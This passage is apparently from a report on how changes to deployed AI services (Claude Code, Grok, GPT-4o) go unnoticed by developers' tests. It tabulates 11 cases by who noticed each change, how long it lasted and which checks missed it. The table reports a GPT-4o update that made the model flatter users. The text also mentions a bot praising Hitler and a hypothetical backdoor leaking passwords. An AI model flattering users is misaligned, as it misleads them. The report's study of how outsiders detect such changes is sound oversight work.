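On 4 March, Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort and explained the change in a notice inside the product. It knew from its tests that results would be slightly worse and delays much shorter, but it misjudged how much users would mind the worse results. Most people kept the new default even after Anthropic made the setting more visible. The company restored the old default on 7 April, after further complaints.

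Anthropic's change of 26 March was supposed to delete Claude's older reasoning once when someone returned to a session after more than an hour, to make resuming cheaper. A bug made the software delete that reasoning again at every later turn. Claude continued to work but increasingly lost the record of why it had made its earlier choices, and users found it forgetful and repetitive. Anthropic believes the bug also made some people reach their usage limits sooner, because the software could no longer reuse stored input.

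The bug went unnoticed in human and automated reviews, several kinds of automated test, and use by Anthropic's own staff. It appeared only in sessions that had been idle for an hour, so a short test would miss it. Two unrelated experiments also made it hard to reproduce. One, a change to how the software displayed Claude's reasoning, suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions, even when staff tested the public version. Engineers took more than a week to find the cause and released a fix on 10 April.

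Anthropic later had two of its models review the faulty code. Opus 4.7 found the bug when it could also see the related code, but Opus 4.6 did not. The test covered only one known bug and did not measure how many false alarms Opus 4.7 would raise on sound code.

The third change was the 16 April instruction for Claude to write at most 25 words between tool calls and usually no more than 100 in a final reply. Anthropic traced the 3% drop to this instruction by removing lines from the system prompt and measuring each line's effect.

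Such a small drop is easy to miss. If it meant that Claude solved 67% of tasks instead of 70%, an operator would need about 3,800 independent tasks for each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the drop at a 5% false-alarm rate. Running the same tasks on both versions would reduce that number, because some of the variation comes from the tasks.

Anthropic said it would test every change to Claude Code's prompt on a broad set of evaluations for each model, and would make those changes easier to audit. Changes that might make the model less capable would go through a longer trial and a gradual release. More of its staff would use exactly the version that customers have, because differences between the staff and customer versions had helped to hide the March bug.

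### Changes that leave no report

*Opaque Epistemic Mediation* (2026) describes a change at xAI that caused no outcry. Researchers noticed it because they had asked Grok to rate the same piece of ethnonationalist pseudo-science twice. In October 2025, the scores Grok 4 gave on the web ranged from 10 to 92 and averaged 33. Two weeks later, they were all between 70 and 75. The average score through the API stayed at about 25.

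The researchers attribute the difference to an undisclosed change in the web version's configuration, but they found no official documentation of one. In November, Musk shared a post that cited internal sources on an update to Grok's prompts. By then, xAI was publishing its prompt for Grok 4 on the web, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025). The shift was too large to be ordinary variation, but its cause is still unconfirmed. There might have been no public record of the shift if the question had not been asked repeatedly.

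Counting this shift, the cases here involve 11 changes. They cannot be used to calculate a detection rate, because people could report only the changes they noticed. Even if every noticed change was publicly reported, these 11 could be half of all the changes that occurred or 1% of them. The outside monitoring that found unexplained changes at many commercial services suggests that public reports miss many changes, though many of those it found were probably harmless.

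The reports probably also exaggerate how often users notice faults before developers do, because a company has less reason to report a fault that its staff fixed before anyone complained. In December 2024, for example, Anthropic's engineers found that their software was dropping the most likely word. The company explained this publicly only nine months later, as background to a worse fault.

The delays in reported cases are also biased toward short ones. The longest here was 44 days, from the start of the routing fault to the end of its repair. A change from the same period that nobody has yet found would have lasted much longer, but it can't be counted. Conspicuous effects are also more likely to become public. People notice within hours when a bot praises Hitler, but they might never notice a backdoor that leaks a few passwords.

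Companies also differ in how much they disclose, and a developer that published nothing would look better in such a count. Anthropic accounts for six of the 11 changes partly because it published two detailed explanations. In the first, it said that it does not usually share so much about its infrastructure.

The cases show that users can notice changes that extensive internal testing missed, and that an operator can approve a change without foreseeing its effect. In the table, "approved" means approved according to the operator.

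| Case | What changed | Approved? | Who noticed | How long it lasted | Checks that missed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok, February 2025 | Prompt told it to ignore some critical sources | No | Users who read the prompt | Start date not given; reversed soon after users' posts | No second approval required |
| Grok, May 2025 | Prompt directed a political response | No | Users and reporters | Several hours | Review, which someone bypassed |
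| Grok, July 2025 | Code update added old instructions | Update apparently yes, instructions no | xAI, which says it observed bad replies; users also posted them | About 16 hours | Pre-release tests; published prompts |
| Grok, autumn 2025 | Ratings on the web version shifted; cause unconfirmed | Unknown | Outside researchers | Unknown | Unknown |
| GPT-4o, April 2025 | Update made it flatter users | Yes, but not the effect | OpenAI, from user feedback and its own data | About 5 days | Offline tests; user trial |
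| Anthropic, routing, 2025 | Requests went to the wrong servers | No, a fault | Users | 30 days to the fix, 44 to full repair | Benchmarks; staff checks; limited releases |
| Anthropic, stray characters, 2025 | Faulty setting corrupted some answers | Deployment yes, effect no | Users reported worse answers; Anthropic found the cause | 8 days | The same checks |
| Anthropic, compiler, 2025 | New code exposed a hidden bug | Code yes, effect no | Anthropic on Haiku 3.5; users' reports pointed to Opus 3 | 9 to 17 days | The same checks |
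| Claude Code, reasoning default, 2026 | Less reasoning by default | Yes, and announced | Users objected | 34 days | None; tests showed a small loss, which Anthropic accepted |
| Claude Code, lost reasoning, 2026 | Bug kept deleting earlier reasoning | Code yes, effect no | Users | 15 days | Code reviews; automated tests; staff use |
| Claude Code, length limit, 2026 | Prompt limited the length of replies | Yes, but not the effect | Anthropic, while investigating complaints | 4 days | Several weeks of internal tests |
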